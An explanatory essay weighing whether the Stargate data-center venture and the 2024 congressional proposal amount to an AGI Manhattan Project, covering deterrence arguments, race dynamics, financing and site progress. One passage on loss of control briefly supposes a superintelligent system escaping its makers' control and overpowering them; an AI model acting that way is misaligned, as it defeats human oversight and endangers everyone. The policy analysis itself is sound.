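# Is Stargate an AGI Manhattan Project, and should the US government back it?

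## The 2024 proposal for a government program to build AGI

On November 19, 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China urged lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive tasks. Two months later, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced at the White House a private plan called Stargate to spend $500 billion on AI data centers. Commentators have compared both with the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that produced the first atomic bombs. The comparison bears on whether the US government should endorse, finance, own or direct the effort to build AGI.

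The idea of a crash program rests on how developers make AI models. They adjust billions of numbers inside a program until it accurately predicts enormous amounts of text and other data. More computing power has tended to produce more capable models. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that the computing power used for training was growing about tenfold every two years. Chips, buildings and electricity therefore make up most of the cost. If AGI comes by this route, building it will require heavy industry as well as frontier science, and the Manhattan Project is the famous US precedent for combining the two.

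### The Manhattan Project and four questions

The Manhattan Project began slowly. After Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, a government committee gave the physicist Enrico Fermi just $6,000 for his research. The full-scale effort started only in December 1941, and the Army took charge the following year under General Leslie Groves. The project cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars, and in its most expensive year it took 0.4% of US economic output. It employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* puts 0.4% of today's economy at about $100 billion, close to Stargate's planned yearly spending.

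Most of the Manhattan Project's money went into factories for enriching uranium and making plutonium, and only a small part into the laboratory at Los Alamos where J. Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the bomb. Army engineers built the project's secret cities, and military police and counterintelligence units guarded them. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* presents the Army's role as a model for today. Private firms did much of the work, but the government owned the plants, the material and the bombs. Du Pont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus one dollar, and Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

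A program can use private contractors and still resemble the Manhattan Project. Better points of comparison are who pays, who owns the result, who directs the work, and what the goal is. In 1943 the federal government paid for the project and owned the result, the Army directed the work, and the goal was a bomb.

### What the commission recommended

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) lists an AGI program first among its ten key recommendations. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China, and all 12 members voted to approve the report. They asked Congress to "establish and fund" a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability, and proposed two tools for doing so.

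The proposal would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and would fund those contracts. Such contracts commit the government to buy for years, and suppliers can use that commitment to raise money and build. The proposal would also assign a "DX rating" to items in the AI supply chain. DX is the government's highest priority rating for defense orders, and suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before all others.

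The proposal resembles the Manhattan Project on two of the four questions, since its goal is explicit and the public would pay. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* notes, however, that the panel offered no specific funding plan. The recommendation also leaves open who would own the finished system and who would command the work. Contracts and priority ratings would suit a large defense purchase from private companies at least as well as they would a state laboratory.

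The commissioners gave competition with China as their reason. They wrote that the United States led in most of the ingredients of AI (computing power, algorithms, data) but that China was advancing quickly and had found some ways around export controls. They called the two countries "neck and neck" across critical technologies more broadly, in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who was then also an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, defended the recommendation to Reuters in stronger terms. Helberg said that China "is racing towards AGI" and that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. Helberg also wanted lighter rules for data centers, a request more relevant to private construction than to a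 state-run program.

Garrison Lovely, a journalist writing a book about the race to build superintelligence, searched the report for evidence of Helberg's claim and found none. The report has 793 pages and 344 endnotes but mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the passages that recommend racing to build it. Lovely turned instead to the AI plan that China's State Council issued in 2017. The plan calls for world leadership in AI by 2030, but its target for the industry, 1 trillion yuan, is only a little above ordinary market forecasts and looks like industrial policy. Lovely also found technical errors in the report, such as references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3", and a flaw in its definition of AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Those are different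 standards, and a program to build AGI would need to specify which one it aimed to meet.

The critique weakens the report more than it settles whether China was racing to build AGI. A public plan from 2017 is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, and Lovely did not claim to know that they were not racing. Still, the burden of proof lay with the commission, which had made a program modeled on the Manhattan Project its top recommendation. Lovely compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. Intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four and the Americans had dozens. Vagle (2026) made the same comparison in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, arguing that people who fear a Chinese victory if the United States slows down misjudge China's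 capabilities. An essay in The National Interest (2025), by contrast, argued that China is applying the lessons of the Manhattan Project to military AI more than the United States is.

### Aschenbrenner's prediction

The idea predates the commission's proposal. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*, and one chapter, *IV. The Project*, predicted that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He was mainly forecasting such a project rather than arguing for one. He wrote as an admirer of private enterprise, but saw no other outcome once officials understood what the technology could do.

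Aschenbrenner expected the government to respond to AI as it had to Covid. In February 2020 almost nobody in government took the virus seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars. He expected models to improve until a frightening event, perhaps a model helping with a bioweapon or the discovery of Chinese spies inside a leading company, changed opinion in Washington around 2026 or 2027. The core research team of a few hundred people would then move to a secure site, and superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task, would follow by 2030.

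*The Project* gives four reasons why the government would get involved. First, a startup cannot protect its models against a determined foreign intelligence service, whereas the government can vet and monitor staff and guard the buildings. Second, a weapon this powerful needs a lawful chain of command, and Aschenbrenner thought it absurd to leave it to "a random CEO". Third, safety would require quick, hard decisions, such as whether to delay a training run while a rival catches up, and competing companies would struggle to make them together. Fourth, only a government could build an alliance of democracies and enforce nonproliferation on everyone else. *The Project* gives security the most weight, treating it as nearly sufficient on its own. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also centers its case for state involvement on security, asserting that Chinese intelligence has almost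 certainly penetrated all the leading American labs.

Aschenbrenner envisioned a looser arrangement than the Manhattan Project and did not expect the military to employ the researchers. The government's relationship with the labs might resemble the Defense Department's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture of cloud providers, AI labs and the government that the labs would join more or less voluntarily. Private companies would have an unusually large role by the standards of weapons of mass destruction, since companies that make parts for nuclear weapons may never possess a finished one. Aschenbrenner also wanted more oversight than there was of the Manhattan Project, which was hidden from Congress and even from the vice president.

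By late 2026 the Trump administration was comparing AI work to the Manhattan Project, but the government had not started a program to build AGI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", and President Trump's order creating the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI, described it as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". CAFE took that wording as a sign of how the administration thinks about AI. But the leading labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions for chips, and company executives still decided when to release a model. The forecast runs to 2028, so it has not failed, but its early stages are late. One part already looks wrong, because Aschenbrenner expected the largest sums to need Congress, and private investors have supplied them.

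### Would a state program invite sabotage?

The most discussed objection comes from people who share Aschenbrenner's view of the stakes. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, published it in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. The paper starts from the assumption that a state with sole possession of superintelligence could gain a "strategic monopoly on power". That state might, for example, locate every nuclear submarine and mobile launcher, or build a missile shield that works. Either would remove a rival's ability to retaliate, which is what now keeps nuclear powers from attacking one another.

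A rival state would fear both that such a project might succeed, leaving the rival's survival dependent on the winner's goodwill, and that the builders might lose control of their system, endangering everyone. Waiting looks bad in either case, and sabotage is comparatively easy because an AI project depends on large, visible and delicate facilities. The rival could covertly corrupt a training run, openly launch a cyberattack or, at the extreme, bomb a data center. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that rivals would sabotage a bid for dominance before it succeeded, and that expecting this should deter states from trying. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

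They offer precedents for considering preventive attacks. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. Neither attack took place, so the history shows that leaders consider such attacks but can also decide against them.

A Manhattan-style program would publicly commit a state to racing for AGI, which is what rivals would want to stop. It would also need a long lead over them, and Hendrycks told Lawfare that nobody could assume a substantial lead any longer. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper he co-wrote, recommends that states build chips at home, adopt AI in their armies and economies, and keep dangerous models away from terrorists. It also recommends that they agree on clear steps of escalation, open data centers to some scrutiny, and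 site them far from cities.

Critics have questioned whether this arrangement is stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which also opposes a race, warns that sabotage could itself lead to military escalation. It adds that defending data centers successfully could increase the danger, because if they became hard to hack or disrupt by stealth, the only remaining threat would be a missile. This also weakens the security case for a government project, since hardening the labs is one of its main attractions. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja reply that no superpower would sit by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They argue that the impulse to sabotage will therefore exist whether or not anyone designs a doctrine around it, and that stabilizing measures can make it less dangerous.

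The reply is persuasive about rivals' motives but weaker on what would trigger a response. Deterrence requires both sides to recognize the forbidden act, and from outside, a training run for superintelligence looks much like one for a commercial chatbot. The argument also applies to private companies. Hendrycks and colleagues write that several "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way with corporate money. If they are right, a privately owned data center is also a target, and federal backing would matter chiefly as a signal to Beijing of American intentions.

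### Does a race defeat its own purpose?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out that the argument for racing to build superintelligence needs two premises: that superintelligence gives its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and well informed enough to know it. They grant both premises for the sake of argument and ask what else follows from them.

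Katzke and Futerman argue that a race makes war more likely, for much the same reasons that Hendrycks and colleagues give. They add that a racing state could escape this danger only if its adversaries didn't understand what superintelligence means, if the project stayed secret, or if its adversaries believed they could still win. The first would contradict the paper's second premise, the project's size rules out secrecy, and if adversaries believe they can still win, the racing state's victory is far from assured. The two note that American advocates have made the threat plain, citing Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has written of using AI to secure "robust military superiority" for democracies. An adversary might then decide that a limited cyber or conventional attack on data centers or chip factories is less risky than permanent inferiority. *Superintelligence and the Triple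 Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war.

Loss of control is the next danger. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of its maker if it escaped control. The advantage is decisive only if capability jumps very fast, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. A fast jump is also when control is hardest, and a race leaves less time for precautions. Even a controlled system would give its controllers enormous power at home, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that American checks and balances would survive it.

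If all this holds, the two countries do not face a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of an arms race, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They face what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. Each would most like both to hold back, and races only for fear that the other will. A little algebra shows how much hangs on that fear. Let *a* be the value to one state of mutual restraint, *b* of racing alone, *c* of a race by both, and *d* of holding back alone while the rival races. With probability *p* that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

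*p* > (*c* − *d*) / [(*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*)].

In a trust dilemma *a* exceeds *b* and *c* exceeds *d*, so a high enough *p* makes restraint rational. In a prisoner's dilemma *b* exceeds *a*, so no value of *p* makes restraint rational. Mutual inspections work by raising *p*. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

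The argument depends on *a* being larger than *b*. A government confident that it could control superintelligence, and win before anyone attacked, would prefer racing alone to any other outcome, and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma. Verification is another weakness. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy. That might be true of a secret government laboratory, but it isn't true of a commercial data center that trains new models and serves paying customers on the same chips.

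The argument also bears less directly on the commission's proposal than its title suggests. The commission proposed a program to build AGI, and Katzke and Futerman concede that with AGI a country might gain more from spreading the technology through its economy than from building it first. On that view the race is less dangerous but also less urgent, and the lower urgency weakens the case for a wartime program.

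### One project or several

A government could avoid an international race and still want to merge the American labs, and the arguments for a merger differ from those for speed. Aschenbrenner makes the strongest argument for a merger, which is that competing companies may each skip precautions they would all prefer to take, whereas a single project with a lead can use part of that lead to work on safety. A single site is also easier to guard than several, and elected officials would oversee it. Aschenbrenner also says that the labs' own governance arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

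Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization, examined the idea in late 2024 and leaned against it. A single Western project would end the rivalry among American companies but might intensify the one with China. It would give spies fewer places to attack but more to steal at each. The net effect on both rivalry and security could therefore go either way. They found the effect on power clearer, because a merger removes the competitors who might otherwise check whoever controls the most capable system. Aschenbrenner argues that courts, Congress and military law have restrained the government's monopoly of force for centuries. But those restraints worked on weapons that need many people to operate them, and in *The Project* he anticipates that AI will have replaced most of the labs' employees by then. He was also "not confident" that a government project would handle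 the safety decisions well, though he expected startups to do worse.

### Critiques of the nuclear analogy

Advocates and most of their opponents reason by analogy to the atomic bomb. By autumn 2026, several scholars had begun to criticize that way of reasoning. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, accepts part of the comparison. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions, so the analogy rightly draws attention to how much power one person can hold. But a warhead kills within the hour on one person's order, while a released model does damage later and at a distance, through the many people who misuse it. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. Gibbons concludes that the US government needs time and room to deal with these threats, which is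 close to the opposite of a sprint. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, likewise put governing AI at home ahead of international frameworks.

In a *Financial Times* column (2026), the historian Adam Tooze challenges the comparison with the Manhattan Project on economic grounds. He describes the project as a model of state industrial policy, run by technocrats, which opened the age of government-funded big science. AI, by contrast, grew out of search engines and advertising. Technology companies first paid for it with their own cash, then turned to Wall Street as the race toward AGI became more expensive. The people in charge are businessmen with large conflicts of interest, so when they warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation, listeners suspect them of protecting their market position.

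*Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026) adds that the comparison is as reassuring as it is alarming, because everyone knows how the Manhattan Project ended and who won. It also reports a colleague's remark about what it would take to stop: Roosevelt could have wound down the bomb program without crashing the stock market.

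## Stargate as announced and as built

On January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office, President Trump hosted three executives at the White House: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and Larry Ellison of the cloud company Oracle. They announced a new company, the Stargate Project. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the company intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, and to begin deploying $100 billion "immediately". Its first equity funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment fund backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, with Son as chairman.

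Trump announced no federal money for Stargate, and Bisnow's *OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle Launch $500B JV For AI Infrastructure Investment* described the funding as private. He offered his endorsement and promised to help with construction. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Hosts Tech Titans at Press Conference Linking Energy and AI* (2025) reported that he tied his new energy orders to AI data centers. He also said he would keep an order President Biden had signed a week before leaving office, which opened Defense and Energy Department land to gigawatt-scale data centers.

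The project was also older than the announcement. RTÉ noted on the day of the announcement that The Information had reported in March 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a $100 billion data center project, including a supercomputer called "Stargate". Builders began clearing land in May 2024 at Abilene, Texas, which became the first Stargate site. Son nevertheless told Trump that "we wouldn't have decided to do this" if Trump had lost the election. That may be true of SoftBank's share, but the decision to build at Abilene came before the election.

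### What the participants said it was for

Son made the most ambitious claims. He said that AGI was coming "very, very soon" but was not the goal, because artificial superintelligence would follow and solve problems that people had never expected to solve. Altman also spoke of AGI getting "built here" and, according to Kowatek's *Trump announces $500B “Stargate” AI infrastructure project with AGI aims*, called Stargate "the most important project of this era". Ellison described AI that would find cancer from tumor fragments in a blood sample and then help make a vaccine against that patient's tumor, according to Gerut's *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son will lead massive $500 billion Stargate project* (2025).

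Trump talked mostly about jobs and buildings. Just Security quotes him promising more than 100,000 American jobs "almost immediately" and admiring the size of the data centers as a former real estate man. He opened his *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (Trump, 2025) by crediting the investment to his election victory. He also called China a competitor and said he wanted the technology to stay in the United States.

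The two men responsible for Stargate's money and operations both named AGI, while the president presented the project as an investment in industry. In the Manhattan Project, by contrast, the government set the goal, and most of the people building the plants did not know what it was.

An earlier promise gave reason to discount the job numbers. Kowatek recalls that in 2017 Trump and the manufacturer Foxconn promised a $10 billion factory in Wisconsin with 13,000 jobs, but Foxconn later cut the plan to $672 million and fewer than 1,500 jobs. The site now houses a Microsoft AI data center.

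### Whether the money was there

Elon Musk attacked the announcement within hours. Musk owned a rival AI company, xAI, and was then advising Trump on cutting government spending. He wrote on X that the partners did not have the money and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman replied that Musk was wrong and invited him to visit the first site. When CNBC asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, about the quarrel, he said he was good for his $80 billion, the amount Microsoft planned to spend on AI data centers that fiscal year. Microsoft was one of Stargate's technology partners but not an equity funder. It could pay for its own data centers largely out of profits, while OpenAI was not profitable.

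The initial pledges, known by May 2025, were $19 billion each from SoftBank and OpenAI and $7 billion each from Oracle and MGX, according to TBPN Digest's *Inside Stargate* (2025), which summarized a Bloomberg report. They add up to $52 billion, about half of the sum due "immediately" and a tenth of the total. JPMorgan was to provide debt, and Son said that nobody needed $500 billion in one day. Musk was therefore right that most of the money did not exist in January. But builders of large projects commonly borrow site by site, once they have a tenant and a contract to show lenders. The harder question was whether OpenAI could find partners willing to borrow on the basis of its promises to pay.

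OpenAI arranged most of Stargate's capacity outside the company announced at the White House. In July 2025, OpenAI and Oracle agreed to develop up to 4.5 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, in a partnership worth more than $300 billion over five years. In September, OpenAI (2025) announced five more sites with Oracle and SoftBank and put the total at nearly 7 GW and over $400 billion. The Oracle sites carried the Stargate name but were outside the joint venture with SoftBank, as heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* noted.

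The joint venture itself stalled. More than a year after the announcement, it had no dedicated team and no facilities under development because the partners disagreed about leadership, structure and who would pay, according to a report by The Information that Chen relayed in *Stargate delays push OpenAI to seek cloud compute alternatives*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers* summarized a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had in practice abandoned the venture by April 2026. OpenAI preferred to lease computing power from others, and called Stargate an "umbrella for our compute strategy".

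This makes the $500 billion hard to audit. The original promise concerned one company's investment, while the later totals add up contracts among many companies, some of which would probably have built data centers for OpenAI even without the Stargate name. OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published the same month, that it had passed its goal of "securing" 10 GW in the United States three years early. Other companies have agreed to build most of that capacity. OpenAI added that financing models and partnership structures "may evolve".

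### What was running by late 2026

Far less capacity was running than had been secured. *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven US sites with over 9 GW planned between them, and only Abilene was running. The count is by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements. The table gives the six sites outside Ohio.

| Site | Planned capacity | Owner of the chips | Latest known state |
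|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Oracle | Six of eight buildings delivered by September 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Oracle | Under construction; first building estimated for August 2027 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Oracle | Under construction; full size projected for late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | SoftBank | Under construction; nothing running in July 2026 |
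| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Oracle | Foundation work in February 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Oracle | Foundation work in March 2026 |

Abilene is a real achievement. The data center company Crusoe built it, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. OpenAI trained its GPT-5.5 model there. On September 10, 2026, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts of power for the computers (the 1.2 GW in the table also covers cooling and other needs). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two buildings started up around November 1. That would bring the campus to 824 megawatts for the computers, with computing power equal to about a million Nvidia H100 chips and a capital cost of $31.2 billion. On those figures, Abilene has the second-most computing power of the sites in Epoch AI's *Data Centers*,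 behind Musk's Colossus 2 in Memphis.

The estimate for the last two buildings is uncertain because Oracle gave no date for them. In April, Epoch AI put Abilene's running capacity at 0.6 GW, then corrected it to 0.3 GW in *OpenAI Stargate*. Buildings that look finished from above may still lack working chips. Epoch AI also lists the third and fourth buildings as running by late May, but Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, reported in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026) that they were still offline in June, three months after the date in their building permits. Cleanview also relayed a report that power and cooling faults had shut the site down for days at a time in its first winter.

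Abilene also ended up smaller than Ellison had described. At the White House he said ten buildings were already under construction and ten more would follow, but the campus has eight. In March 2026 OpenAI dropped a plan to expand it to 2.1 GW, saying it would put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took the adjoining 900 MW.

The other sites are much further behind, and their schedules have changed. In Shackelford County, the developer Vantage had promised to hand over the first building in late 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* now gives February 2027 as the building's expected completion date, with the computers expected to start running six months later. The campus obtained a permit for most of its power only on November 19, 2026, when Texas approved 620 gas engines with a combined capacity of 2.6 GW (Thomas 2026, in Cleanview's newsletter). The state had ended a two-month pause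 on such permits only days earlier. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned on pausing all data center permits until new rules were in place.

Nearly two years into a four-year plan, a single campus worth about 6% of the promised $500 billion was running. That figure understates progress a little, because it leaves out money already spent on unfinished sites and because data centers open late in construction. Financing had also become easier for at least one partner. In November 2026 Oracle said it had raised all the money it needed for its current round of building for OpenAI, partly from its own suppliers. ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), summarizing a review by Datacenter Knowledge at the eighteen-month mark, concluded that the organizers still had to prove they could turn a grand idea into infrastructure. Since then they have opened more of Abilene, and OpenAI has enlarged the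 plan. In August it leased a 10 GW campus, as large as the whole original goal, from a SoftBank subsidiary (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

### Stargate abroad

In May 2025 OpenAI began using the Stargate name abroad through a program called OpenAI for Countries. It offered to help governments build data centers in their own countries and adapt ChatGPT to local needs, and asked them to invest in Stargate in return. OpenAI argued that countries that cannot get American AI systems will build on Chinese ones.

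The first project abroad was Stargate UAE, a planned 1 GW cluster inside a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 agreed to build it, and OpenAI and Oracle agreed to operate it. The first 200 MW were due in 2026. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser and chairs MGX, the fund that invested in Stargate in the United States. The Emirati government therefore has much closer ties to Stargate than the US government does.

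Washington has one strong lever over the Abu Dhabi site, because nobody may ship Nvidia's best chips there without an export license. Under a preliminary agreement that news agencies reported in May 2025, the Emirates could import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. The Commerce Department moved more cautiously, approving the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for G42 in November 2025, on condition that the company met security and reporting requirements.

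Some members of Congress and former security officials feared that G42 might pass chips on to China. G42 had worked with Chinese companies, including Huawei, and in early 2024 a House committee had asked for an investigation of those ties. The critics also argued that even if every chip stayed in place, the United States would be putting some of the world's most powerful computers under the jurisdiction of an autocracy, which could use them as leverage or steal the models running on them.

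G42 answered that it had sold its Chinese investments and removed Huawei's equipment. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, dismissed the fear of smuggling, arguing that the chips come in server racks that are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so an inspector can visit and count them. Inspections are a good answer to theft of the hardware, but they don't stop a Chinese company from renting time on the machines through an intermediary. Preventing that would require checks on customers. Inspections also don't address the objection about jurisdiction.

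The 2026 war with Iran added a danger that had received less attention. In April, *What's Up with the Stargate Project?* (Jander, 2026) listed Iranian missiles among the threats to the Abu Dhabi project. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned that a rival might attack data centers to stop a bid for superintelligence, but Iran was not competing to build AGI. The site was at risk because it was within range of Iran's missiles during a war.

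Financing problems disrupted OpenAI's European plans. The company paused a British data center in April 2026, blaming regulation and energy costs, but Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told the *Financial Times* that only "the financing environment for OpenAI" had changed. At Narvik in Norway, Microsoft took over the lease, and OpenAI arranged to rent computing power from Microsoft instead. One person involved said developers preferred Microsoft as a tenant because it was more creditworthy.

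### Who pays, owns and directs, and to what end

Private companies and their lenders pay for Stargate, along with one foreign state through MGX. Oracle or SoftBank owns the chips, developers such as Crusoe and Vantage build the campuses, OpenAI owns the models, and the US government owns no part of the project.

OpenAI directs the work, to the extent that anyone does. It chose its sites from more than 300 proposals in over 30 states, and it could abandon the Abilene expansion and leave the space to a competitor. No contractor on the Manhattan Project could have done that with a uranium plant. Public officials can slow or stop a site, but most who can do so work for states and towns. After the Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that the company would keep building and had to think about how to "keep investing to meet customer demand",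 according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026).

Stargate resembles the Manhattan Project more closely in its goal. OpenAI named AGI in the first announcement, and in April 2026 it still described Stargate as the computing foundation for delivering AGI's benefits. But OpenAI uses the same buildings to train new models and to answer paying users' questions. It relies on revenue from those users to help pay for the training, whereas the Manhattan Project had no product to sell while it worked on the bomb.

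Some writers think ownership is the wrong test. In September 2026 the economist Pippa Malmgren argued in *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project* that AI already fills that role, and tied the claim to the Genesis Mission. Malmgren (2026) describes a White House that wants to take control of science away from a bureaucracy too attached to its orthodoxies. One of her examples of orthodoxy is the belief that stress and spicy food cause stomach ulcers, which doctors held until two Australian scientists showed that bacteria cause them.

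Stargate's private ownership matters because OpenAI decides what to train at Abilene and whom to sell it to. Du Pont, by contrast, built Hanford on the Army's orders and handed over the plutonium. This difference weakens the best argument for comparing Stargate to the Manhattan Project. That argument holds that the Manhattan Project mattered because a president made one technology a national priority and reorganized American science around it. Trump has made AI such a priority, the argument goes, and he can leave the factories to private firms, much as Roosevelt used Du Pont. Stargate would then be a supplier to the national effort, and who owns it would matter little.

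## Federal help for OpenAI's data centers and who bears the risk

OpenAI asked the White House for financial help on October 27, 2025, nine months after announcing Stargate as a private venture. In a letter to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer argued that a shortage of electricity threatened the American lead in AI (Lehane, 2025). China had added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had added only 51 GW. Data center builders often waited more than two years for critical equipment because manufacturers could not keep up with demand.

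The first of Lehane's two main financial requests was for Congress to extend its tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, AI servers and grid equipment such as transformers. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) put the credit at 35%. A tax credit comes straight off a company's tax bill, so the Treasury would in effect pay 35 cents of every qualifying dollar. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the Abilene campus at $31.2 billion, so the credit would be worth about $10.9 billion if the whole cost qualified. Lehane argued that the credit would make capital cheaper and draw in private investors.

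He also asked for grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, especially where China distorts the market, as in copper and electrical steel. A loan guarantee is a government promise to repay the lender if the borrower cannot. A guarantee costs the public little if the borrower repays, whereas a tax credit costs the Treasury money either way.

### The "backstop" dispute

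On November 5, Sarah Friar told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that a federal "backstop" could help finance the chips OpenAI needed. She reasoned that a guarantee makes a loan safer, so lenders charge less interest and lend more for each dollar the owner invests. She backed off within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word had muddied her point.

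David Sacks replied the next day. "There will be no federal bailout for AI," he wrote, adding that the country had at least five leading AI developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. He did want to make permitting and power generation easier.

Altman wrote the same day that OpenAI did "not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters", and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad business decisions. He acknowledged that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States, but considered those a different matter. Domestic factories would strengthen a supply chain the whole country depends on, while a guarantee for a data center would mostly benefit the company using it. The distinction is reasonable, but cheaper factories would also help OpenAI, because it is among the largest buyers of AI chips.

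Altman's denial and Lehane's letter conflict less over guarantees than over subsidy. Lehane asked for guarantees for manufacturers, which fits Altman's account, but he also explicitly asked for the tax credit for AI data centers. Altman disclaimed only guarantees, so his statement was literally accurate, but a reader would hardly have guessed from it that OpenAI wanted taxpayers to cover about a third of the cost of data centers like its own. Lehane was also somewhat ambiguous about whether the guarantees might extend to data centers. He wanted them to expand "industrial base capacity", and earlier in the letter he had listed data center construction among the stages of the AI buildout held back by a weak industrial base.

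Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, read the phrase in its broadest sense. In a November 2025 letter to Sacks and Kratsios, she wrote that OpenAI had asked for loan guarantees or grants that could prop up risky investments in commercial data centers. She was right about the tax credit, but her claim about guarantees went further than Lehane's wording, which had introduced that request as help for manufacturers.

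### The Ohio campus

The government has since helped OpenAI in ways that neither Sacks nor Altman had ruled out. In August 2026, OpenAI leased the 10 GW PORTS-Pike Technology Campus in Pike County, Ohio, from SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary. About 8 GW of that power is for the computers. OpenAI (2026) did not use the name Stargate when it announced the lease.

Part of the campus will stand on the grounds of the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, where the government enriched uranium during the Cold War by a method that Manhattan Project engineers first used on a large scale at Oak Ridge. The plant stopped enriching uranium in 2001. The Department of Energy (2026) is leasing land there to an affiliate of SB Energy, which has agreed to pay for faster cleanup of the site. But only two of the 17 data centers are planned for the federal reservation, according to WKKJ's *Public Benefits Being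 Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026). Most of the rest of the campus is on private land nearby.

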